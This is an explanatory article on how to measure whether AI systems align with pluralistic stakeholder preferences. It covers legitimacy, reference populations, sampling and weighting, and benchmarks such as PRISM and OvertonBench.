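# Measuring whether AI systems are aligned with pluralistic stakeholder preferences: legitimacy, inclusiveness and quality of justification

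## Legitimacy, inclusiveness and justification as things to measure

AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. People disagree about values, but the same systems serve them. For example, one chatbot answers questions about assisted dying for both devout and secular users, and one piece of software may sort every benefit claim in a country. Pluralistic alignment is the part of the field that tries to make a system responsive to people with different values, without averaging their preferences into one. A system's stakeholders are all the people whose interests its answers or decisions affect, whether or not they use it.

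How well an AI system aligns with the differing preferences of its stakeholders is partly an empirical question, and researchers have started to build measures for it. Most of these measures assess legitimacy, inclusiveness or the quality of the reasons behind a decision. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, even though they sound similar.

### Why the average preference is a poor target

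Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they pick. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this method assumes a model should fit the "average" human preference. It therefore treats differences between people as noise.

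Averaging also has a theoretical argument behind it, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out before rejecting it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about social choice. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility function has to be a weighted sum of individual ones:

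U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is how much person i values outcome x, and wᵢ is a fixed weight. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal.

If a policy gives nine people a gain of 1 each and a tenth person a loss of 5, the equally weighted sum is +4 and the policy passes. The total doesn't show that one person bears the whole loss, or why. RLHF is cruder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result that it is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their place in each voter's ranking. With only two options, the policy wins by nine votes to one, and the size of the tenth person's loss has no effect.

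In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, criticizes the preferences being averaged rather than the method of averaging. He notes that people want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and that they also have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone who grew up with few chances may ask for little because they have learned to expect little. Averaging carries these problems into the result. Giving people better information doesn't solve this, since a well-informed and perfectly logical person can still want to hurt somebody.

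Gabriel doubts that any current moral theory is the whole truth, but even if one were, building it into AI systems wouldn't help much. Its discoverer could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone. Thoughtful people go on disagreeing about how to live, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it.

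Gabriel asks which principles people could regard as fair while they continue to disagree, rather than which principles are true. He considers principles that different traditions already support for their own reasons (human rights are the leading candidate), principles that people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or social position, and principles that result from voting and public discussion. On this view, a vote makes a principle binding in a way that good arguments alone do not, because people have then agreed to live under it. AI systems that make decisions on a national scale might need such backing, though less powerful ones may not.

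In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI should be aligned with the outcomes of fair processes. Applying this to the popular formula that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless", they find the formula incomplete and think its usual defence is the wrong kind of justification.

If the participants hold harmful values, a fair agreement among them can endorse those values. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises this objection to agreement-based alignment and proposes a non-negotiable floor that comes before any negotiation. Gabriel similarly warns against tying AI closely to present-day morality, given how many past injustices seemed fine to people at the time. But a floor doesn't escape the original problem, because people also disagree about what belongs in it, and someone has to justify it to those who object. Still, it seems clear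 that a count of endorsements can't be the whole standard, however fair the procedure that produced it.

### Three properties that come apart

Measurement researchers use the term "construct" for the property a metric is meant to capture, as opposed to the number it returns. The constructs here are legitimacy, inclusiveness and quality of justification.

- **Legitimacy** is the standing of a decision or decision-maker that is entitled to people's compliance.
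- **Inclusiveness** is how far the affected groups are consulted, represented in the output and able to influence the result.
- **Justification quality** is how well the reasons given for a decision stand up to questions from those it affects.

Inclusiveness already has parts that can separate, since an agency can hold a hundred hearings and ignore them all.

Suppose a school district invites every neighbourhood to help write the admissions rule for a popular school. Every group speaks and votes, and the final text includes amendments from each of them. The rule favours children born in spring, because a confident speaker persuaded the meeting that they learn faster. The process is hard to fault on inclusiveness, but the reason for the rule would not hold up if the parent of an autumn child asked for evidence.

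The reverse can happen when a company writes careful, well-argued rules for how its chatbot discusses elections, without anyone having asked it to. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses a similar case, the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content moderation and publish reasoned opinions. Such a body can make moderation less arbitrary, but it can't explain why Meta should hold so much power over public speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a similar distinction that the philosopher John Simmons draws for states. In Simmons's view, having a state may be justified because it is morally better than having none, but a particular state can bind a particular person only if that person has actually consented.

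Followers of Rawls can reply to Simmons that legitimacy is about justifying coercion, so the right sort of reasons create authority. Other theorists make equal participation the condition for legitimacy. A researcher who scores the company's rules for legitimacy must take a side in this dispute, but usually doesn't say so.

Popularity does not protect against harm either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that if most of the people who label training data fail to notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their majority judgement will almost certainly cause harm. A poll of users might well find broad approval of the system, even though the harm falls on the few people whom the material demeans. The decision to train it this way could be illegitimate, or it could be legitimate but unjust. Rawls allowed that institutions can be legitimate but unjust,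 while some other theorists define legitimacy as a minimum of justice and would withdraw it sooner.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model against a written list of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives controversial outputs enough epistemic justification, meaning good grounds for thinking them right, and that none supplies political legitimacy.

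### What people believe and what they have reason to accept

"Legitimacy" has two senses, and it matters which one a study uses. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people believe that a decision or decision-maker is entitled to their compliance. The sociologist Max Weber based his account of authority on this belief. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision or decision-maker really is entitled to compliance, which is a moral question that researchers cannot settle with a survey alone.

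Abiri focuses on perceived legitimacy and makes a good case that engineers neglect it. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. The evidence comes mostly from the history of social media, where platforms gave far more people a voice and still lost public trust. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because critics complained about harmful content as well as about who controlled the platforms.

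People's belief that an institution is legitimate can also be manufactured or based on a mistake. Abiri cites the political theorist David Beetham for the sociological sense of legitimacy. In Beetham's formulation, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. This suggests going beyond an ordinary poll by finding out what people think rightful authority requires, then checking whether the institution meets those requirements.

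A similar distinction applies to agreement. Acceptance is what people say or show they will go along with, while acceptability is what they would have good reason to go along with, whatever they now say. A tenant who doesn't know she can appeal may accept an eviction she has good reason to fight, and a driver may object to a speed limit outside his children's school even though he has good reason to accept it.

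Philosophers have tried to define acceptability precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* offers the principle that a coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member has a sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when something supports it and nothing defeats it. Under this principle, the law is not justified if even one person lacks such a reason, whereas in the sum above nine small gains outweighed one large loss.

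Theorists soften this demanding standard by idealising people, asking what each would endorse with better information and clearer thinking. They also disagree about whether everyone needs the same reason. The "consensus" view requires reasons that people can share, or at least assess by common standards. On the "convergence" view, a law can meet the standard even if people support it for different reasons, as when one citizen backs a poverty programme on religious grounds and another because it saves money. An AI system that tailors its explanation to each listener could seem acceptable on the convergence view but evasive on the consensus view.

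The idealising makes measurement hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes reasonable acceptability as a middle ground between consent and truth. It has to mean more than what people already consent to, or it would add nothing to a poll, but it can't mean whatever is true, because then nobody's perspective would matter. Some philosophers doubt that a stable position exists between the two. Even if one exists, researchers can't observe reasonable acceptability directly, and checking a measure of it by asking people whether they accept the result risks being circular.

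### Answers, rules and processes

Evaluators also need to specify what they are scoring. It could be a single answer, such as a chatbot's reply about abortion or a letter refusing a loan, or the decision rule behind thousands of such answers. It could also be the process that made the rule, which covers who wrote it, whom they consulted, and how anyone can get it changed.

Political philosophers also debate what needs justifying, a question they call "granularity". Rawls applied public justification to constitutional essentials and basic questions of justice, while Jonathan Quong applies it to individual laws. Gabriel reports that Mahendra Prasad has proposed a tiered approach for AI, in which people might delegate the choice of low-level rules but the system's "constitution" would need stronger endorsement.

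A grade at one level is weak evidence of the grade at the next. A sound rule produces a bad answer when the system misreads a form, and a fair process can produce a foolish rule, as it did in the school district. Still, one level can sometimes substitute for another. Abiri suggests that where nobody can explain each decision, an operator can publish stable principles, write short letters explaining the consequential ones, and offer a real second look.

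### Three kinds of pluralism

For answers, most of the field uses the vocabulary of Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

An **Overton pluralistic** model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the set of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Formally, for a query x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers y, and the model should output all of W(x) rather than one member. An answer is reasonable if it passes either of two different tests: the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or significant parts of the population would agree with it. If the window wrongly includes a fringe view, the model will present that view as a serious alternative.

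A **steerably pluralistic** model responds to a query x in a way that faithfully reflects a chosen attribute a, such as a philosophical school or a culture. Someone must decide which attributes to allow. Broad ones invite stereotypes, as when a request to answer "as a Muslim would" ignores the differences among more than a billion people.

A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as members of a reference population G would. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey, but it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their frequency in G, and somebody has to choose G.

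*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism with a city considering more car-free streets. An Overton answer presents the cases for broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and no change. A steerable model, told to prioritise people with limited mobility, reasons consistently from that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of the public hold the three positions, a distributional model picks them in those proportions.

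They also show how a perfect overall match can mislead. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other favour option A. A model that swaps these two figures still matches the public's overall support of 50% exactly, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

All three kinds describe outputs, so they cover at most one part of inclusiveness, which is representation. A model could reproduce a nation's opinions exactly even if its makers had consulted no one. The three kinds also suit answers better than decisions. A chatbot can present three views on car-free streets, but a city has to decide whether to close a street to cars.

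### Whether a number measures anything

Two social science terms, reliability and validity, come up whenever someone proposes a score. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a simple question to explain each: "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity.

A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed much. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a respected New York teacher whose effectiveness score, calculated from pupils' test results, went from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year. Teachers don't change that much in a year, so the measure was at fault. Where several people or models do the scoring, reliability also includes how far they agree with one another.

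Validity is harder to establish, because a score can be consistent and still be wrong. Some American health systems used software to find the patients with the greatest care needs, with the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had worse access to care, so their costs misrepresented their needs. In one model that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, although the country's health disparities might suggest the opposite pattern. Measuring cost more accurately would not have fixed the problem, because cost was the wrong measure of need.

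Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into steps. Researchers start with a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by "legitimacy", and narrow it to an explicit definition, such as the belief among affected residents that a housing office has the right to decide. They then design an instrument, such as a survey question with a sampling plan and a scoring rule, and use it to produce measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the vague concept to the instrument, so nobody can tell what the resulting numbers measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) finds that evidence of validity is still systematically lacking for AI benchmarks.

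Skipping the definition is especially harmful when people dispute the concept itself. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disagreements over fairness formulas are really about values. Legitimacy seems similar. A researcher who follows Simmons would count actual consent, while one who follows Rawls would examine reasons, so their scores would differ even if neither made a technical mistake.

There is no agreed list of correct legitimacy scores, so researchers have to judge a measure's validity from several kinds of partial evidence. They can ask whether the measure covers the whole concept (content validity), whether it agrees with sound measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and whether it is distinct from measures of other things (discriminant validity). A legitimacy survey whose results track only whether respondents got what they wanted would lack discriminant validity. Researchers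 can also check whether people who score a decision as legitimate comply with it more (predictive validity).

None of this can be done mechanically, and measures can agree with each other and still be wrong. Courts in the United States have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It uses arrests as a proxy for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate well with those of other tools that also count arrests, but Jacobs and Wallach note that this would create a false sense of security, since every tool would share the same flaw.

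### An example: the housing list

Later calculations use an invented case in which a city has too few social flats and lets an AI system rank the applicants. The system reads each application, applies the city's ranking rule, places the household on a list and writes a letter explaining the result. Gabriel, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that AI in public institutions must meet a standard of public justification and pay particular attention to the worst-off, and a housing list is a natural place to apply both requirements.

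The city must choose between two rules. Under rule P, the system ranks households by time on the waiting list and breaks ties by need, such as overcrowding, illness or the risk of homelessness. Under rule Q, it ranks them by need and breaks ties by waiting time. Some residents see a queue as a promise that the city shouldn't break. Others think an empty flat should go to whoever is suffering most without one. Neither view is unreasonable, and no wording of the letter can satisfy both sides, because each flat goes to one household.

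The people affected fall into three groups by how long they have lived in the city:

| Group | Length of residence | Share of those affected |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than ten years | 60% |
| B | Three to ten years | 30% |
| C | Less than three years | 10% |

For now, "those affected" means the applicants and their households, though whom to count is open to dispute. Each letter is a single answer, P and Q are decision rules, and the process is how the city picks between them. Newcomers in group C haven't waited long, so rule P tends to put them near the bottom. But people's groups don't determine their opinions. A long-settled resident in group A may favour Q on principle, or because her flat is damp.

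## Choosing whose judgement counts

In the housing example, "those affected" means the applicants and their households. A taxpayer who helps fund the flats or a family abroad hoping to join a relative in the city could object to that definition. Every metric of pluralistic alignment compares a system with the judgements of some set of people, called the reference population. The same system can score well against one population and badly against another, so researchers have to choose the population before they calculate anything.

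### Why a vote can't settle who votes

Political theorists call the question of who should get a vote the boundary problem. When Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, and many thought that suburban commuters should have had a vote too. The city could have held an earlier referendum on whether to include the commuters, but then someone would have had to decide who voted in that one. Arrhenius describes this infinite regress in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Some theorists conclude from it that democratic theory can't set its own boundaries, but Arrhenius is less pessimistic. A voting procedure can't choose its own voters, but people adopt voting for a reason, such as sharing power fairly, and that reason can help to show who should vote.

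Most proposals start from one of two principles. The all-affected principle, which the political scientist Robert Dahl put into its modern form in 1970, gives people a right to take part in decisions that affect them. The all-subjected principle gives that right to those who have to obey the decisions.

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin identified a problem with the all-affected principle. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. So nobody can list the people actually affected until the decision has been made. Goodin's solution is to include everyone the decision could possibly affect. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) summarises this as giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

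Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, disputes the difficulty and defends a version of the all-affected principle that covers only the people actually affected. Saunders, in *Defining the demos*, opposes enlarging the group of voters and would instead limit what it may do to outsiders, much as the law lets individuals run their own lives but not injure others.

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, asks why having an interest in a decision should give anyone a right to make it. Job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment and are entitled to fair consideration, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Miller finds the all-subjected principle more plausible, because people who must live under enforceable rules risk domination, and a vote gives them some protection.

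However, the all-subjected principle may not keep the group small. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states now write laws on terrorism and counterfeiting that apply to foreigners anywhere. Miller replies that a law most foreigners have never heard of doesn't shape their lives in the way that matters. Miller seems right about ordinary cases, but his reply turns a legal test into a judgement about how much a rule shapes someone's life, which people will also disagree about.

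### Users, non-users, people abroad and future people

The two principles can give very different reference populations for an AI system. The city's housing system helps to exercise public authority, so applicants are fairly clearly subject to it. A chatbot can't legally bind anyone, so a strict reading of the all-subjected principle would give nobody a say over how it answers, even if it influences what millions of people believe. Miller admits a similar gap in the example of a residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings. The association coerces no one, but the residents should still have a say.

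Users are the easiest people to ask, and much feedback on chatbots comes from them. They are also a self-selected group, since people who dislike a system tend to stop using it. The direct users of the housing system are the city's staff. Applicants may never use the software, so a survey of user satisfaction could leave out everyone on the waiting list.

A vote can exclude people abroad who will be affected by the result. Arrhenius illustrates this with an imagined nuclear test, in which the American government lets its citizens vote on whether the fallout should land on Nevada or on Mexico, and they choose Mexico. An AI company could do something similar by asking its American users which languages should get less safety testing. A large majority might sincerely choose the languages they don't speak.

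Future people can't give ratings, so only proxies can speak for them. For example, children who will need a flat in twenty years have an interest in whether the city keeps a housing queue, but a survey of their proxies measures the proxies' judgement.

None of this shows that every metric must poll the whole world. Miller distinguishes between considering someone's interests and giving them a vote. An evaluator can likewise check how a rule treats future applicants without pretending to know their opinions. And while an election needs one result, a study can report separate scores for applicants, all residents and staff. Someone still has to choose which populations to include and which score to act on, but readers can at least see how much the score depends on the population chosen.

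### From a population to a sample

Researchers can rarely ask a whole population, so they draw a sample from the people they can reach, called the sampling frame. If the city emails a survey to applicants, the frame is the applicants with a working email address. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but still leaves out everyone outside the frame.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is a well-known early example that shows both the value and the limits of wider sampling. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world they ran 33 national studies, with quotas so that countries with many online workers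 wouldn't dominate. But they recruited only English speakers on Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

The models' rankings depended on who judged them and on the topic. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones. Rankings from random groups of 100 people were also quite noisy, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

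Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses for everyone. They drew a small group, let it pick the model with the highest average rating, and measured how the wider population rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American data, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to make slightly better choices than representative groups for the population as a whole, but those choices left non-white participants worse off, which the overall average would not show.

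No model came close to suiting everyone. The most popular one in the American sample was the top choice only 45% of the time it appeared, even though participants compared at most four answers. The models are old now, but the experiment still shows that who is recruited can change which model ranks first.

Stratification gives researchers more control over who ends up in the sample. They divide the population into groups, or strata, and draw a set number from each. Suppose the city can afford to interview 300 people from its three residence groups. A proportional sample has 180 people from group A, 90 from B and 30 from C, the newcomers. An equal sample has 100 from each. The usual measure of sampling error for a percentage is the standard error:

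SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share who hold an opinion and n is the number of people asked. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error for newcomers is about 9 percentage points with the proportional sample and 5 with the equal sample. For the whole city, the equal sample raises the standard error from 2.9 points to 3.4 after weighting each group by its share of the population. That loss of precision seems acceptable if the city wants to know what newcomers think.

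### How much each group counts

To turn group results into one figure, researchers multiply each group's result by a weight and add them up. Wu and Bodhwani write this as a mixture, in which w<sub>g</sub> is group g's share of the population:

P(y | x) = Σ w<sub>g</sub> P(y | x, g)

The left side is the share of the whole population that gives answer y to question x, and P(y | x, g) is the share within group g. The formula only works if everyone belongs to exactly one group. It also only describes a population, so it can't settle whether groups ought to count by size.

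Suppose that 40% of group A, 50% of group B and 90% of group C support rule Q, which puts need before waiting time. The overall result depends on the weights:

| Weighting rule | A | B | C | Support for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 60% | 30% | 10% | 48% |
| Each member of C counts three times | 50% | 25% | 25% | 55% |
| Every group counts equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60% |

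Rule Q loses in the first row and wins in the other two, although people's judgements are the same in all three. Counting every group equally also makes the result depend on how the analyst divides people into groups.

There is a serious argument for giving more weight to people with more at stake. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighting votes by stakes because it gives people more control over their own lives. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who wants it to pass, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If the most affected person's vote has a weight of, say, 6 and the others have 1 each, all three pass and everyone gets what matters most to them.

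One worry about weighting people by their stakes is that rich people have a stake in more decisions. Goodin and Tanasoca would give each person the same total voting power to spread across all the decisions that affect them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would adjust the weights for how well off people are. Angell and Huseby reject both rules because a large sum of money isn't necessarily a strong interest. A poor community about to lose a place central to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire investor. Using stakes in a metric is also difficult in practice, since someone has to measure them, and applicants who know that greater need gives them more weight have a reason to overstate it. Weighting people equally is easier to defend as a default, provided that the study also reports results for each group separately.

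### What an average hides, and what finer groups cost

The earlier example, in which a model swaps two equal groups' levels of support, 80% and 20%, shows why results are needed for each group separately. Total variation distance, a common measure of the gap between a model and people, is half the sum of the absolute differences across all the options. For the whole population it is 0, a perfect score, because both totals are 50%. For each group it is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, which is very poor. Wu and Bodhwani offer this as a mathematical possibility and don't claim to have found a real model that does it.

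Errors don't have to be so symmetrical to cancel out. Suppose a model predicts that 45% of group A, 50% of group B and 60% of group C support rule Q. Its overall estimate is 48%, which is exactly right. The model is 5 points too high for the long-settled residents and 30 points too low for the newcomers, but there are six times as many long-settled residents, so the errors offset each other. A system can therefore look accurate overall while being much less accurate for a small group.

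Reporting results by group reveals such errors, but small groups give noisy results. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *People Shaping AI*, describes a forum on AI agents in November 2025 with 503 participants from the United States and India. For a simple random sample of that size, the standard error is about 2.2 points when opinion is evenly split. A group that makes up 5% of the sample has about 25 members, and its standard error is about 10 points:

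√(0.5 × 0.5/25) = 0.10

If half of those 25 people support something, the true figure for their group could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With so few people, researchers would probably detect a 30-point error in a model's prediction but could easily miss a 10-point one. They would need about 500 members of the group to measure its views as precisely as those of the whole sample. If they sample groups in proportion to their size, that means recruiting roughly 10,000 people.

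Splitting people by age, gender and religion at once makes the groups smaller still and produces false alarms. If a study tests a perfect model on twenty small groups, using the usual 95% intervals, about one group should show an error by chance. Researchers can make the estimates more stable by using data from similar groups, but this assumes that the groups really are similar. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, because a model that produces differences there is stereotyping.

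### People can only choose from the menu

A perfect sample can still give a misleading result if the options are too narrow. If a survey offers only rules P and Q, a resident who wants a points system combining need and waiting time has to pick one of them or skip the question. If she picks one, the survey counts her as a supporter of a rule she doesn't want.

The same thing happens when people compare chatbot answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, people's ratings won't reveal this difference, however many are collected.

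To find out how common this is, they surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. Two answers were hand-picked to express opposite values, a third to strike a balance between them, and the fourth was a model's default answer. The analysis used two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

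People in every country spread widely across both dimensions. When 21 leading models wrote in English, almost all their answers fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Zhang and colleagues marked off that corner using the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people's scores lay inside it. However, another language model classified the models' answers, with 80–91% accuracy on labelled examples, and the main analysis left out cases where people chose the default answer, which may make the models look further from people than they are. Still, such a strong concentration of model answers is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

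The usual way to build a menu of answers is to sample several from a model independently. When the researchers did this, on average only 15% of four-answer sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed security. Asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%.

They then tested whether this affects what a model can learn. Using PRISM's opening requests, they compared the original answers from 21 models with answers that one model wrote to differ from each other. A judge model, which stands in for a human rater, picked the answer closest to a given value, and the researchers fine-tuned other models on those choices. With the original answers, the fine-tuned models beat the same models before fine-tuning only about half the time, close to chance. With the more varied answers, they won about 70–90% of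 the time. Because the same judge made the choices and scored the results, the experiment shows that more varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not that people with that preference liked the new models more.

Zhang and colleagues used the wider menus to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can study disagreement over the same answers, whereas in PRISM people mostly wrote their own requests. The annotators are a separate and less representative group than the 15,000 survey participants. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but Zhang and colleagues avoid calling it representative because they didn't match it on education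 or region, as they did with the survey. A model still writes the menu, so any view it doesn't produce when prompted for variety remains missing.

### Whose views researchers have measured so far

Wu and Bodhwani sorted the literature up to October 14, 2026 by the kind of pluralism it evaluates and by the people it uses as a standard. Of 70 relevant works, 29 specified both clearly enough to include. Some of the 29 appear in more than one cell, which gives 38 entries:

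| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton (covers the range of views) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable (follows a chosen perspective) | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional (matches how common views are) | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The most important gaps here are the two zeros in the Overton row, where the survey found no work that measured coverage separately by country or subgroup. Researchers have checked whether answers cover the views of a general pool of people, but an answer could score well on that measure while missing a view that is common among newcomers and rare among everyone else.

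Studies may exist where the table shows zeros, because Wu and Bodhwani searched for particular terms, applied strict criteria, and relied on a single round of coding with no second coder. The table excludes PRISM and Community Alignment because they supply data about people's preferences without setting one of the three kinds of pluralism as a target. One of the four Overton entries is also a borderline case. Still, the gap is consistent with the work required, since a study of coverage has to collect and check a whole set of views, and doing this by group means repeating it for each one.

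Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would put the same disputed question to several well-sampled groups and collect the views each group puts forward. Every group would then say which of these views are relevant or defensible. A view would count for a group only if people in that group supported it, so a model would get no credit for a stereotype. With ten groups and a standard error of 5 points in each, the study would need about 1,000 people per question, though the same people could answer many questions.

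## Measuring how many viewpoints an answer represents

An Overton pluralistic answer gives the whole range of reasonable views on a question. To score one, researchers need a list of those views and a way to tell whether the answer includes each one. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OvertonBench, a benchmark for language models that gets both from members of the public.

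### From ratings to a score

The participants were 1,208 English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific and matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. All 60 questions are matters of opinion. Fifteen concern political issues such as gun control and the death penalty, and the other 45 come from PRISM and cover subjects like religion, family and work. Each participant received three questions at random, so each question went to about 60 people.

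For every question, participants wrote a short statement of their view. They then read answers from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each represented their perspective, which produced 28,992 ratings. Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

These votes determine the list of views. A clustering program groups people who voted alike and chooses the number of groups for each question based on how cleanly the voters separate. On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. The groups therefore reflect real disagreement, but they also have much in common.

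An answer covers a view if the people in that group give it a mean rating of at least 4, which stands for "mostly represented". If W(x) is the set of views on question x, the coverage of model M's answer is:

Coverage(M, x) = (number of views in W(x) that the answer covers) / (number of views in W(x))

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. This counts a view with two holders as much as a view with forty, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted version:

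Weighted coverage(M, x) = Σ s(y) c(y)

Here s(y) is the share of participants who hold view y, and c(y) is 1 if the answer covers y and 0 if it doesn't.

On the question of whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, the clustering found six views. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them. About 61% of participants held the first view, which favored stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% held the second, which favored some regulation but also supported gun rights. Its plain score is 2/6 = 0.33, and its weighted score is 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six views, so they scored 0 on both.

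### How the models scored

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' plain scores over all 60 questions ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to just under 0.42 for DeepSeek V3 (the paper's summary gives the range as 0.35–0.41). Only Gemma's score differed from the average by more than chance would easily explain.

| | Plain score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
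| An imaginary answer covering one view per question | 0.169 | 0.524 (the largest view) |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

In the pooled row, a view counts as covered if any of the eight answers covers it. Someone who read all eight would still miss almost a third of the views.

Covering only the most common view on each question would give a weighted score of 0.524, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, so a large group's mean rating can easily stay below the cutoff of 4. If so, some of the shortfall comes from the cutoff rather than from what the answers left out.

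The rankings also depend heavily on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last. On the questions from PRISM, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini was significantly below average. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that o4-mini was the best overall. The benchmark is better evidence that all these models leave out many views than that any one of them is the most pluralistic.

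A model can look politically neutral and still represent few viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues took the 15 political questions from a study in which people compared answers for partisan slant, so they could compare coverage with perceived slant. Among the seven models in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). One possible reason is that a bland, centrist answer offends neither party but leaves out most of what people think. With only seven models, though, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

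### What OvertonBench counts as a view

Under the formal definition, an answer covers a view if a majority of its holders feel represented. The test uses their mean rating instead, which can give a different result. Suppose ten people hold a view, and six of them rate an answer 5 while the other four rate it 1. A majority feels fully represented, but the mean is 3.4, so the answer fails. If five people rate it 5 and five rate it 3, the mean is exactly 4, so the answer passes without a majority feeling represented.

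The cutoff also affects the ranking somewhat. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered it in steps from 4.0 to 3.6, the same three models stayed on top. The typical rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.64, which means that about five of the 28 pairs among the eight models switched order.

A larger change is in what counts as a "reasonable" view. Under the original definition, a view can qualify because evidence supports it or because a significant part of the population holds it. In OvertonBench, a view belongs to the window if a cluster of participants holds it, with no check of the evidence. For example, one question is which conspiracy theory is likely to be true, and an answer earns credit for representing each cluster's opinion, however weak the case for it.

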